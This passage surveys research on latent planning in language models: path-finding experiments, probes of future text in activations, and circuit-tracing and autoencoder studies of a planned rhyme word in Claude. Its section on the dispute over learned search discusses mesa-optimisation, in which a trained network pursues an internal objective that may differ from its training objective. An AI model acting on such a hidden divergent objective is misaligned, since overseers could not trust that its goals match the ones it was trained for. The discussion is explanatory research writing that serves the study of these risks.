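Later studies support the view that the training signal is the obstacle. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, traces the failure to too much supervision and presents several changes that let standard language-model architectures solve the task. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that models succeed when trained to predict several future tokens at once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), models that were also trained to predict their own next internal state solved nearly 100% of the star graphs.

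Without such changes, models can learn to look ahead a few steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, asked for only the first point on the path, which removes the cheat. Each model trained on paths of a single length and had to answer without writing any reasoning. The researchers recorded the greatest length at which a model reliably beat chance:

| Model | Greatest path length |
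|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, after further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples in the prompt | 7 |

The large models handled many paths much better, but long paths only slightly better. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and newer models may do better. The researchers also could not train GPT-5.4 on the task, so seven is a lower limit for it.

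Language models trained on paths of length six, seven or eight never beat chance, but some trained on length five beat chance at lengths up to eight. The longer problems need only more repetitions of the same operation, so these models could carry out a procedure that they could not discover from the longer problems alone. Training on a mix of easy and hard problems helps models discover the procedure. Xu and colleagues cite *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) as showing that small transformers learned from such a mix and handled at least 15 steps in one forward pass.

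### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs removes teacher forcing, so a model that begins with 7, 12 has to continue from 12, ends at 5 and gets no reward. The failure of the whole path now counts against the first choice, and the ability to follow a path once its start is given no longer helps. But a reward for the complete path is as all-or-nothing as the loss on the first point, so it still doesn't help the model find the right first step. Reinforcement learning therefore solves only half of the problem that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe.

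*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* analyses a different path-finding task, in which the model must learn the graph from example paths. Under supervised training, the best solution reproduces how often each next point appears in the examples. If seven out of ten examples with a given target and current point went next to point k, the model gives k a probability of 0.7. For a combination of target and current point absent from the examples, its output could be anything, even if joining two known paths would give the solution.

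When the reward is 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, a common form of reinforcement learning is equivalent to supervised training on the correct paths that the model itself produced. It improves on training with the original examples alone because the model, while exploring, sometimes finds correct paths that those examples lacked. However, the model's answers became less and less varied, even after it had solved every training problem. These results are for a one-layer transformer, and they concern what a model learns about a graph, not whether it simulates a route.

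Reinforcement learning can also encourage a model to write out its thinking. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) defines thinking as actions that earn no reward and leave the outside world unchanged, but lead to better actions later. For a language model, these are the reasoning tokens that do not count as part of the answer. The definition raises a puzzle because delay reduces rewards, so the best possible policy would act at once and never think.

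Their solution is that thinking pays while the policy is still imperfect. Suppose that the best an agent can do by acting at once is worth 0.3. Its policy also contains a better way of behaving, worth 0.7, which a certain thought would trigger. With a discount of 0.9, thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so training favours the thought. If the agent later learns to behave just as well without it, acting at once is worth 0.7 and the thought disappears. In general, an improvement step adds a thought c, which moves the agent from thought state τ to τ′, only if

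γV(s, τ′) > Q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action a

Model-free training is therefore enough to produce thinking if the policy already contains useful behaviour for thoughts to trigger. Pretraining on text could supply that behaviour. Hanna and Corrado gave 11 language models sums of five four-digit numbers, with and without the running totals written into the prompt. The totals raised one 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.9% to 95.2%, and every other model improved by at least 28 percentage points. The researchers supplied the correct totals, so the test shows that correct intermediate text helps, but it does not show that a model would write such text on its own.

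They also trained an agent on a 5-by-5 grid. It first learned to go to one corner after signal A and to the opposite corner after signal B. The new task was to visit both corners in order, with a reward only at the end. An agent that could produce the signals itself learned this much faster than one that could not, and agents without the earlier training never learned it. The successful agent produced A, walked to the first corner, produced B and walked to the second. It chose between skills it already had without predicting where its steps would lead, so thinking in this sense need not involve search. This thinking is also an action the agent takes, which for a language model means writing text, not latent planning.

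### Fixed computation per token

A more basic objection is that a transformer runs the same number of layers for every token, however hard the next one is to predict. Planning problems have no fixed limit on the steps they require, and longer or more complicated ones can require many more. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who studies automated planning, and colleagues have argued on these grounds that a language model that produces one token at a time cannot really plan, and instead retrieves something that resembles a plan from its training data. In 2023, they tested language models on planning tasks and found that the models often failed.

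A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot be a general planner that solves problems of every size in one forward pass. It could still plan a limited number of steps ahead, and that limit can be high in principle. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) proves that wide enough transformers can solve search tasks such as finding shortest paths with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

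The saving comes from working on all parts of a graph in parallel. If every point first records which points it can reach in one step, it can then combine its record with those of the points it reaches, and so cover two steps, then four, then eight. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer with k layers can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3) steps, for k ≥ 3

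This gives 5 steps with five layers and 129 with ten. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* found that a trained network used this kind of parallel expansion, but that learning became harder on larger graphs and adding parameters did not help. Xu and colleagues also measured far fewer steps than the formula allows, so for now the limit seems to come more from training than from the number of layers.

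Another reply is that a model doesn't start afresh at each token. By the five-hundredth token, it can use activations from 499 earlier positions, and the task with the sines shows that a network can learn to spread work over them. This lets the model do more work in parallel. But a late layer's results can return to the early layers only through the text the model writes, so no chain of dependent calculations within the activations can be longer than the number of layers.

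Written reasoning removes this limit. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer that writes out each move can do depth-first search with just two layers. This search follows one branch until it fails, then backs up to try another. They also prove that a two-layer transformer can learn this from suitable examples. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, models that learned to write the path backwards solved problems of length 20 after only 20 training updates. But *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* reports that written reasoning did not overcome the difficulty with larger graphs.

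The last reply, which is a partial concession, is that many planning problems have easy solutions that need no search. Kambhampati and colleagues used Blocksworld, a standard test that involves rearranging stacks of blocks. One can always solve it by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Xu and colleagues avoided Blocksworld because simple rules can do fairly well on it. A language model may therefore produce a valid plan with a fixed amount of computation, but its success is then little evidence of whether it considered any future states.

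### The dispute over learned search

Even if a network can contain a search procedure, training might not produce one. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) made this question important in AI safety and introduced the term "mesa-optimisation". Gradient descent is an optimiser because it searches for weights that score well on the training objective. A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that itself searches for outputs or plans that score well on its own internal objective. The danger is that this objective may differ from the training objective, even if both lead to the same behaviour on the training examples.

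A main argument for expecting networks to plan internally is that training favours simple solutions, and that a search procedure with a simple objective is a compact way to act well in many situations. For example, a chess program that searches can be short, while a table listing the best move in every position would not fit on any computer.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post, challenges both the preference for short programs and the neglect of how much computation they need. The short chess program is slow because it has to examine many positions before every move. A neural network has a fixed number of weights and a fixed amount of computation per forward pass. There is no benefit to leaving weights unused, and computation used to compare options can't be used to improve a direct estimate. On this view, gradient descent is more likely to produce a large collection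 of heuristics, or rules of thumb for particular kinds of situation. The argument covers only search, and other kinds of internal optimisation, such as a few steps of gradient descent within a forward pass, could still be efficient.

In the forum debates that followed, one reply argued that training favours simple behaviour even though the loss does not measure program length. Training starts from random weights, so if simple behaviour corresponds to a larger share of the possible weight settings, gradient descent will tend to reach it. This does not settle whether search with a simple objective is simpler than a collection of heuristics when both have to be built from a network's weights, and participants on both sides recognised that they lacked direct evidence on this.

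Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "search" means. The critics mean listing possible actions and evaluating their consequences, which takes a lot of computation. Some defenders mean any general method for solving a broad class of problems. People solve hard problems by breaking them into parts and using analogies, and may evaluate only a few dozen options, so general problem-solving need not take much computation. The critics answer that this definition is too broad, because it would include a procedure that solves equations directly without considering alternatives.

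Whether training favours planning or heuristics should also depend on the range of tasks. A network that learns one narrow task gains little from a general method, so training should favour heuristics. As the range of tasks grows, separate heuristics for each become harder to store, and a general method becomes more valuable. Reasoning models strengthen the case that deliberation is worth the extra computation, since developers now pay for thousands of extra tokens per answer. But these models deliberate across many forward passes, while the critics' argument was about a single pass.

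The experiments suggest that it also matters whether training can find the best solution, which both sides leave out. On the star graph, no heuristic beats chance, so a network needs some form of look-ahead to do better. Training still failed to produce look-ahead beyond a few steps unless it included easier problems or written intermediate steps. The network that learned to plan in Sokoban had similar help, because it received a reward for each box it placed as well as for finishing the level. Ordinary text may also help in this way, since it contains many small problems that need a word or two of foresight and a few that need much more. If so, language models are more likely to form short plans than long ones.

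## Information about future text in a model's activations

A language model that plans its text must hold some information about words it has not yet written. Researchers look for this information by recording the model's activations at a chosen token and trying to predict from them what the model will write later. They may try to predict a particular token, the topic of the next paragraph, or a property of the whole answer, such as its length. The Sokoban studies also began with probes, which researchers could use to look for the plan at each square of the board. Text has no equivalent of the board's squares, so researchers have to choose what to look for and how far ahead.

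### A few tokens ahead

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of how much information a language model's activations at one position and one layer contain about the tokens after the next one. It used GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J predicts "New", but the activations at "in" might also contain information about "York" and "City".

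Their most successful method used GPT-J to decode its own activations. They copied the activations at "in" into a second run of the model, on an unrelated prompt, and checked whether that run continued as the first one had. The prompt was ten artificial tokens that they had trained to bring out as much information as possible. To predict tokens further ahead, they also supplied the tokens in between, so the second run already had "New" when it predicted "York".

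This method predicted later tokens with more than 48% accuracy at its best layer, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. Accuracy for the token after next ranged from 26% where GPT-J was least confident in its prediction to 95% where it was most confident. Pal and colleagues tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and only up to four tokens ahead. The signal may not extend much further, since Ma and Rui later found that it fades in ordinary text by eight tokens ahead.

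The Madison Square Garden example also shows how such a result can arise without a long-range plan. To choose "New", the model has to represent New York in some form, and that representation also contains information about "York". This is a breadcrumb, as defined in the previous section, because the same information helps to predict the next token, "New".

### The coming paragraph

In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode the content of a whole paragraph before a model wrote it. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, at the token that marks a paragraph break. One decoder copies these activations into a run of the model with an otherwise empty context and lets the model write from there. The other uses a linear map to convert the activations into a numerical summary of a text, which a separate program turns into words.

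The researchers compared the decoded paragraphs with the real ones using a similarity score, on which higher numbers mean closer in meaning. For comparison, they also had the model write from an empty context, from the first few tokens of the real paragraph, and from the whole preceding text:

| Information supplied | Similarity to the real paragraph |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Activations, copied into an empty context | 0.43 |
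| First five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| Activations, converted by the linear map | 0.55 |
| Whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The activations at the break therefore provide about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens do. They reveal the topic better than the details. The linear map produced a paragraph in the right general subject area 76% of the time, but only 3% of its paragraphs shared details and some supporting facts with the original. Copying the activations raised the latter figure to 15%, and rewriting from the whole preceding text raised it to 79%.

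Results were weaker for longer texts. A linear map could often recover an answer's general subject from the activations just before the answer began, but only 24% of the decoded outlines matched even minimal details.

Pochinkov and colleagues also examined when the information appears, using the larger Gemma-2-9B and texts that switch from one topic to another, such as from blockchain to Mayan architecture. They decoded the activations at tokens around the break and measured how similar the results were to the second topic. Across 20 pairs of topics, the similarity averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They concluded that Gemma is "relatively myopic" and concentrates on the current paragraph. At the break, the model needs the new topic to choose the next word, so this information also has an immediate use.

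### Properties of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked furthest ahead in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*. They trained probes to predict six properties of the finished answer from the model's activations at the end of the prompt. The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so they could detect more complicated patterns than linear probes can.

Two of the properties concern structure: the length of an answer and the number of steps in a mathematical solution. Two concern content: which animal the model will introduce into a story, and which multiple-choice option it will choose after explaining its reasoning. The last two properties the probe predicts are whether the model will answer a hard question correctly and whether it will correctly judge if a statement is true.

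The researchers tested chat and base versions of four models with seven or eight billion parameters. A base model has had no further training to follow instructions. They also tested whether a probe trained on one collection of prompts worked on another. For Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the rank correlations between predicted and actual values were as follows, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering and 0 no relationship:

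| Property and version | Same collection | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length, chat | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Answer length, base | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning steps, chat | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Reasoning steps, base | 0.84 | 0.66 |

For the other four properties, the baseline was chance, which is 25% for the four animals, 20% for the five answer options and 50% for the two yes-or-no properties. The probes were more accurate than chance on all four, including on new collections of prompts. Within each family of models, accuracy also improved with model size.

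Dong and colleagues count a successful prediction as evidence of planning, but a model presumably does not plan some of these properties, such as a wrong answer to a medical question. A probe that predicts the error may be detecting that the question is difficult or that the model lacks the relevant facts. Similarly, a hard mathematics problem needs more steps than an easy one, so a probe could predict the number of steps from the problem's difficulty even if the model has not planned any of them. The animal and the multiple-choice answer are better candidates for planning, because they are specific choices that appear later in the text.

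Two further results are hard to interpret. When the researchers applied the probes at later points in an answer, accuracy fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model begins with a global plan, turns to local details and then returns to the plan. But they had trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the dip could also mean that the model stores the same information differently while it writes. The researchers also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers or name the animal they would choose, and the models did far worse than the probes. The activations therefore contained information that the models could not report, but it is unclear whether the models used it.

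### Measuring shared information without a probe

Besides working out answers that the model never computed, a trained probe can mislead because its accuracy depends on how hard the target is to guess. If a later token is always a full stop, a probe will predict it perfectly from activations that contain no information about it. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training a predictor and measured mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

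I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. Suppose A and B each take two values equally often. If they always match, knowing one determines the other, and they share 1 bit of information. If they match 90% of the time, they share 0.53 bits, and if they are independent, they share none. The full stop that never varies also shares none, however well a probe predicts it.

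To use the formula, the researchers had to count how often each pair of values occurs, which is impossible with raw activations because no two sets are alike. They therefore trained a compressor that converts a block of activations into a short list of numbers, then replaces that list with the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed set of typical lists. A decoder uses the entry to reconstruct an approximation of the original activations. The researchers trained the compressor only to make this reconstruction accurate, without showing it the text the model would write next.

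In one task, the compression reduced an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes. The reconstruction error was 75% of the size of the original activations, so most of the detail was lost. In tests on artificial data with known mutual information, the codes preserved the order of stronger and weaker relationships but not the exact amounts. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore compare values only within an experiment.

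They trained small models on three kinds of data: an artificial grammar, whose rules determine which symbols may follow one another; a path-finding task similar to the star graphs, but with the same start and goal every time; and ordinary web text. For the first two, they trained one version of the model to predict the next token and another to predict several future tokens at once.

To measure how far ahead a model had prepared, researchers compressed all its activations on the prompt, except those in the last layer, into one code. For each later position, they compressed the last layer's activations, which determine the token written there, into another code. They then measured how much information the prompt's code shared with each later position's code.

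In the grammar, shared information was highest for the first token the model wrote and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. Training on several tokens at once slowed the decline only slightly. On short paths, by contrast, with two points between start and goal, the prompt's activations shared more information with the second point than with the first. On long paths, with four points in between, shared information stayed fairly high throughout. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model traces the path back from the goal and so finds the points nearest the goal first, but they also note that the last point may simply be less uncertain.

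The horizon thus depends on the task, as one would expect if training produces look-ahead only where it lowers the loss. However, a model can have a long horizon by this measure without planning successfully. Each long-path puzzle has two correct routes and one dead end of the same length, so picking one of the three at random would succeed about two-thirds of the time. The model trained on single tokens did no better than guessing, succeeding 60% of the time, yet its activations still shared a good deal of information with the later steps.

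For web text, the researchers examined which activations share information with the model's next choice of token, and found that the last layers and the most recent 16 tokens shared the most. They did not measure horizons in the same way here, so their evidence for long horizons comes from small models trained on puzzles.

### Correct paths the model did not take

The two correct routes let the researchers test whether a model that writes one also keeps information about the other. For puzzles the model solved, they measured how much information the prompt's activations shared with the unused correct route and divided it by the amount shared with a dead end. All the routes share the start, and the correct ones also share the goal, but they have no other points in common.

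| Training | Ratio, short paths | Solved, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Solved, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio of 1 would mean that the activations contain equal information about the unused solution and the dead end. All four ratios are above 1, so the activations contain more information about the unused solution. The ratios for short and long paths are not directly comparable, because the researchers compressed each short path as a whole into a code but averaged over individual points for long ones.

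Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this branch awareness. It is relevant to evaluation, which is the hardest part of Bush and colleagues' definition of planning to establish. But a model can retain both routes without comparing them. For example, a procedure that works backwards from the goal will pass through both correct routes and miss the dead end, even if it then writes whichever route it completes first. The two routes are also equally long and equally correct, so the task provides no basis for ranking one above the other.

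To show that a model compares two routes, an experimenter would have to change how the network represents the value of one route and see the model switch to the other. Cruz found something close to this in chess, where disrupting one line of play often made Leela favour the alternative. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so their results show that the activations contain information about alternatives, but not that the model compares them.

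### Why readable does not mean planned

The studies of paragraphs and whole answers define planning by what can be read from a model's activations. Pochinkov and colleagues say that a model plans at a given scale if its activations reveal content at that scale before the model writes it. This definition makes planning easy to test, but they warn that a powerful probe could indicate a plan where there is none, and that a failed probe could miss a real one.

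Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the definition is too broad. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model only has to add 2 each time. Using mutual information removes part of this problem, because a sequence that never varies shares no information with anything. But if the starting number varies between prompts, the activations at the first number share a great deal of information with the tenth number, even though the model still only adds 2.

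In ordinary text, the topic of the prompt can play the same role as the starting number. Suppose a story begins at a pond. The model's activations at the end of the prompt represent the pond, because the setting affects how the story continues. If stories set at ponds often introduce frogs, a probe can learn to predict "frog" whenever it detects a pond. But the model may not select an animal until it reaches the noun, when it can attend to the word "pond". In that case, the probe would predict "frog" correctly even though the activations it reads don't represent a frog.

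Bush and colleagues dealt with this problem in Sokoban by training matching probes on the raw board. The equivalent here would be a predictor given only the prompt's words, a much more demanding baseline than chance. Dong and colleagues offer some evidence against a simple shortcut. Their probes for length and reasoning steps did poorly in the early layers and best in the middle ones, so the information takes some computation to produce. But that computation could be what the model ordinarily does to interpret the question.

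Hanna and Ameisen tested the animal result directly, in an appendix. They gave several models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept the cases with the four most common animals and trained probes like the original ones. On Llama-3-8B, which the original study also used, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1 at every layer but the first, similar to the original result. Probes on two of the newer Qwen3 models scored near 0.6, and those on the rest scored below 0.5.

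They then paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. At the last token of the first prompt, they replaced the activations in every layer with those from the second prompt and let the model write. If these activations had fixed the choice of animal, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model they tested, and it changed to any other animal in fewer than 30%. The information the probe had read therefore mostly did not determine the animal.

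This is strong evidence against a plan stored at that one position, but weaker evidence against a plan elsewhere. The model could still attend to every earlier token of the original prompt and could have recovered a choice from those tokens. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several representations contribute to the choice, an experimenter would have to change all of them. They also report that the swap worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the Qwen3 models.

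In the original paper, Dong and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism. They discuss a model that answers yes-or-no questions in either English or French. A probe could tell "oui" from "yes" just by detecting the language of the first word. To block such shortcuts, they had models explain their reasoning before answering, so that the first token would not reveal the choice. A probe could still work from the prompt's topic, and the precaution does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. Dong and colleagues leave the question of use to future intervention experiments.

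*Future Lens* and *ParaScopes* go further than an ordinary probe. They copy activations into a new context, where the model itself turns them into text. But the new context contains almost nothing else for the model to use. In the original context, the model can use all the preceding text, and it might write the same paragraph even without the copied information.

A better test would change the model's representation of a future word in its original context and examine the words that come before it. A change in the later word alone would not be enough to show planning, since a model could store "fox" at the start and retrieve it when the noun is due, without using it to write the words in between. The causal definition that Hanna and Ameisen use therefore also requires the representation to shape the words leading up to the planned one. Their animal stories offer little chance to see this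 influence. One model introduced "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit an owl just as well. If replacing the representation of "fox" with "owl" made the model mention a flutter of wings before it named the animal, the new representation would have influenced the words leading up to "owl".

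## The planned rhyme word in Claude

Rhyming verse suits such a test because the first line of a couplet restricts how the second can end. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a lightweight language model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With the most probable token selected at each step, the model produced the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

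The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense in the sentence. A model could improvise, writing "His hunger was like a starving" without regard to the rhyme and only then looking for a word that fits both the rhyme and the sentence. Or it could pick "rabbit" before starting the line and choose the other words to lead up to it. Improvising is riskier because the line may reach a point where no rhyming word makes sense.

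The researchers set out to show that the model did not plan, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work. They expected to find two parallel paths at the end of the line, one for meaning and one for rhyme.

### Tracing a word back through the model

Both hypotheses predict the same couplet, so the researchers had to trace how the model produced it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes their method. Each layer of a transformer has two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes the information at each position. The method keeps the attention and replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using features.

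Training penalises the transcoder for having many features active at once, which encourages each feature to represent something specific. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. To label a feature, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most strongly.

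The original model with its MLPs swapped for features is called the replacement model. For each prompt, the researchers hold its attention patterns at their original values and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and one feature's direct effect on another becomes a simple product:

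contribution of s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The total input to a feature is the sum of these contributions. Suppose a feature for the sound "it" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 into a "rabbit" feature, while a feature for carrots has an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.5. They contribute 3 and 0.5, so most of the "rabbit" feature's input comes from the sound feature.

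An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow, and the researchers can follow the arrows backwards from an output word. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

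The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model might reach the same output in a different way. The researchers test it by changing feature activations in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues started from the final "rabbit" and worked backwards. They found important parts of the graph at the line break, the token between the two lines. Features active at the word "it" activate features for similar-sounding words. These activate features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model has written any of the second line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features then activate other features at the end of the second line, which promote "rabbit" as the next token.

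So far, "rabbit" could be a stored word that has no effect until the end of the line. To test this, the researchers traced "like", the fourth word of the line, in the same way. The graph for "like" also includes the "rabbit" features at the line break. There they strengthen features that are usually active before comparisons such as "like a", and a comparison is one way to connect someone's hunger to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit".

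The researchers also had the model rewrite the whole line after an intervention, with 500 samples for each experiment. Suppressing "rabbit" led to a new line ending in "habit". Adding a feature for "green" led to a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. This feature, which they had found in a different poem, responds to the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so it is not specific to planned endings.

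Next, they intervened at one token at a time, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", adding "green", and measuring the probability of a different final word. The intervention worked only at the line break. This is an important control, because a strong push that produced "green" for reasons unrelated to planning would presumably also work at tokens closer to the end of the line. The line break is therefore the planning site in this couplet, where changing the planned word changes what the model goes on to write.

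To test whether the effect extended beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". One line listed as a success ends in "a timid hare", which suggests that the "rabbit" feature represents the animal as well as the word.

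These lines lead naturally to their new endings, as they would if the model were writing towards a planned word. However, a general push towards greenery could also produce "meadow" and "verdant". The change to "like" in the carrot couplet is better evidence that the planned word shapes the line, since "like" has no particular connection with rabbits.

### What the tracing can miss

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may lack features for the other planned words, or the model may not always plan. The 70% success rate measures how often the model follows an injected word, not how often it chooses one in advance by itself, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Across all the behaviours they studied, the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts. They present the published cases as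 proof that certain mechanisms exist and don't estimate how common those mechanisms are.

The replacement model is also incomplete. Without prompt-specific corrections, the best transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built for a small 18-layer model matched that model's most likely next token only 50% of the time. They excluded the easiest cases by testing only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The corrections close the gap, but nobody can interpret them. Because the method copies the original model's attention patterns, a graph can show that information from the line break reached "like" but not why the model moved it there.

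A transcoder may also leave out intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a tiny network built to compute a logical function in two steps. A transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly but represented the calculation as a single step. The penalty on active features encourages such shortcuts because one early feature can contribute to several layers while adding little to the penalty. The rhyme graph could therefore be missing steps between the sound of "it" and the two candidates, including any that compare the candidates.

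The interventions are less vulnerable to these problems because the researchers performed them on Claude itself. But outsiders cannot repeat them, since Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Other researchers have studied open models instead. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that many of these models held rhyme information at the line break but only one relied on it.

### Reading the plan as text

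Anthropic researchers later returned to the carrot couplet with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a different tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the model to translate activations into text and back. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single token and layer and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. If h stands for the original activations and ĥ for the reconstructed ones, training reduces the average of

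‖h − ĥ‖²

A description that allows an accurate reconstruction must contain much of the information in the activations, but this formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model would need to represent to continue a passage. After this stage, the reconstructions typically explained 30 to 40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raised this to 60 to 80%.

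At the line break, before Opus 4.6 has written any of the second line, the description repeatedly mentions a rabbit. It suggests endings such as "He was a hungry rabbit" and "That silly habit", which contain the same two candidates the earlier study found in Haiku. It also wrongly identifies "rabbit" as the last word so far, although the line ends in "grab it". Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), notes that the description also quotes a phrase about a white jacket that is not in the prompt.

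The text alone is weak evidence of a plan because the verbalizer is a copy of Claude. If the activations encoded only that a line about a carrot ended in "grab it", the verbalizer might come up with "rabbit" on its own. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than the activations contain.

Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee accurate text either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by starting one autoencoder on deliberately false summaries. After training, it explained 68% of the variation, compared with 70% for an autoencoder started on ordinary summaries, but 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more accurate. When it describes the text the model has read, about 64% of its claims about the theme are plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24%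 for details. Claims about the model's plans are harder to check because there is no text to compare them with.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the claim about the rhyme by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, gave them a direction in which to push the model's activations at the line break:

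h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the size of the push relative to the original activations. When α was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often. One of the lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

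The experiment shows that changing the activations at the line break can change the ending in Opus 4.6 too. It is weaker evidence of planning than the Haiku experiments because the edited description contained the word "mouse", and the researchers acknowledge that the change may simply have made "mouse" more likely in general. They changed the activations only at the line break, so they could not rule this out by comparing the effect at other positions. The experiment also tested only the rhyme words, not the description's other claims.

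In a more precise test, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break entirely with the reconstruction from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. The plan may have more influence at a different layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may lose part of it. On Haiku, the replacement consistently produced "mouse" when they used the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. A second method therefore supports the original finding about Haiku, although both methods come from the same company.

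### Forward and backward planning

The Haiku experiments inspired the causal definition of latent planning that Hanna and Ameisen use. A model that has read n tokens is planning a later word or concept t if it has an internal representation of t that meets two conditions:

1. In forward planning, the representation causes the model to produce t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1, so at least one other token comes first.
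2. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to produce earlier words that make t fit.

Hanna and Ameisen use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show why both conditions are necessary. A model plans forward if it already represents Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But "is" would come next whatever the capital was called, so a model can predict it without knowing the answer. Unless the representation of Austin also causes the model to write "is", there is no backward planning, and the model has only retrieved a fact one word early.

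The three cases compare as follows:

| Representation | Effect on the later word | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|
| "Austin" at "Texas" (hypothetical) | Removing it prevents "Austin" | None expected, since "is" fits any capital |
| "Rabbit" at the line break, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppressing it changes the ending to "habit" | Suppressing it changes "like" |
| "Rabbit" at the line break, Claude Opus 4.6 | Editing it changes the ending about half the time | Not established |

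Backward planning can only show up where the wording depends on the planned word. The Austin sentence allows almost no choice of wording, so finding no effect on "is" would be weak evidence that the same model couldn't plan backwards elsewhere. A couplet is a better test because the second line can be worded in many ways.

### Whether two candidates amount to a search

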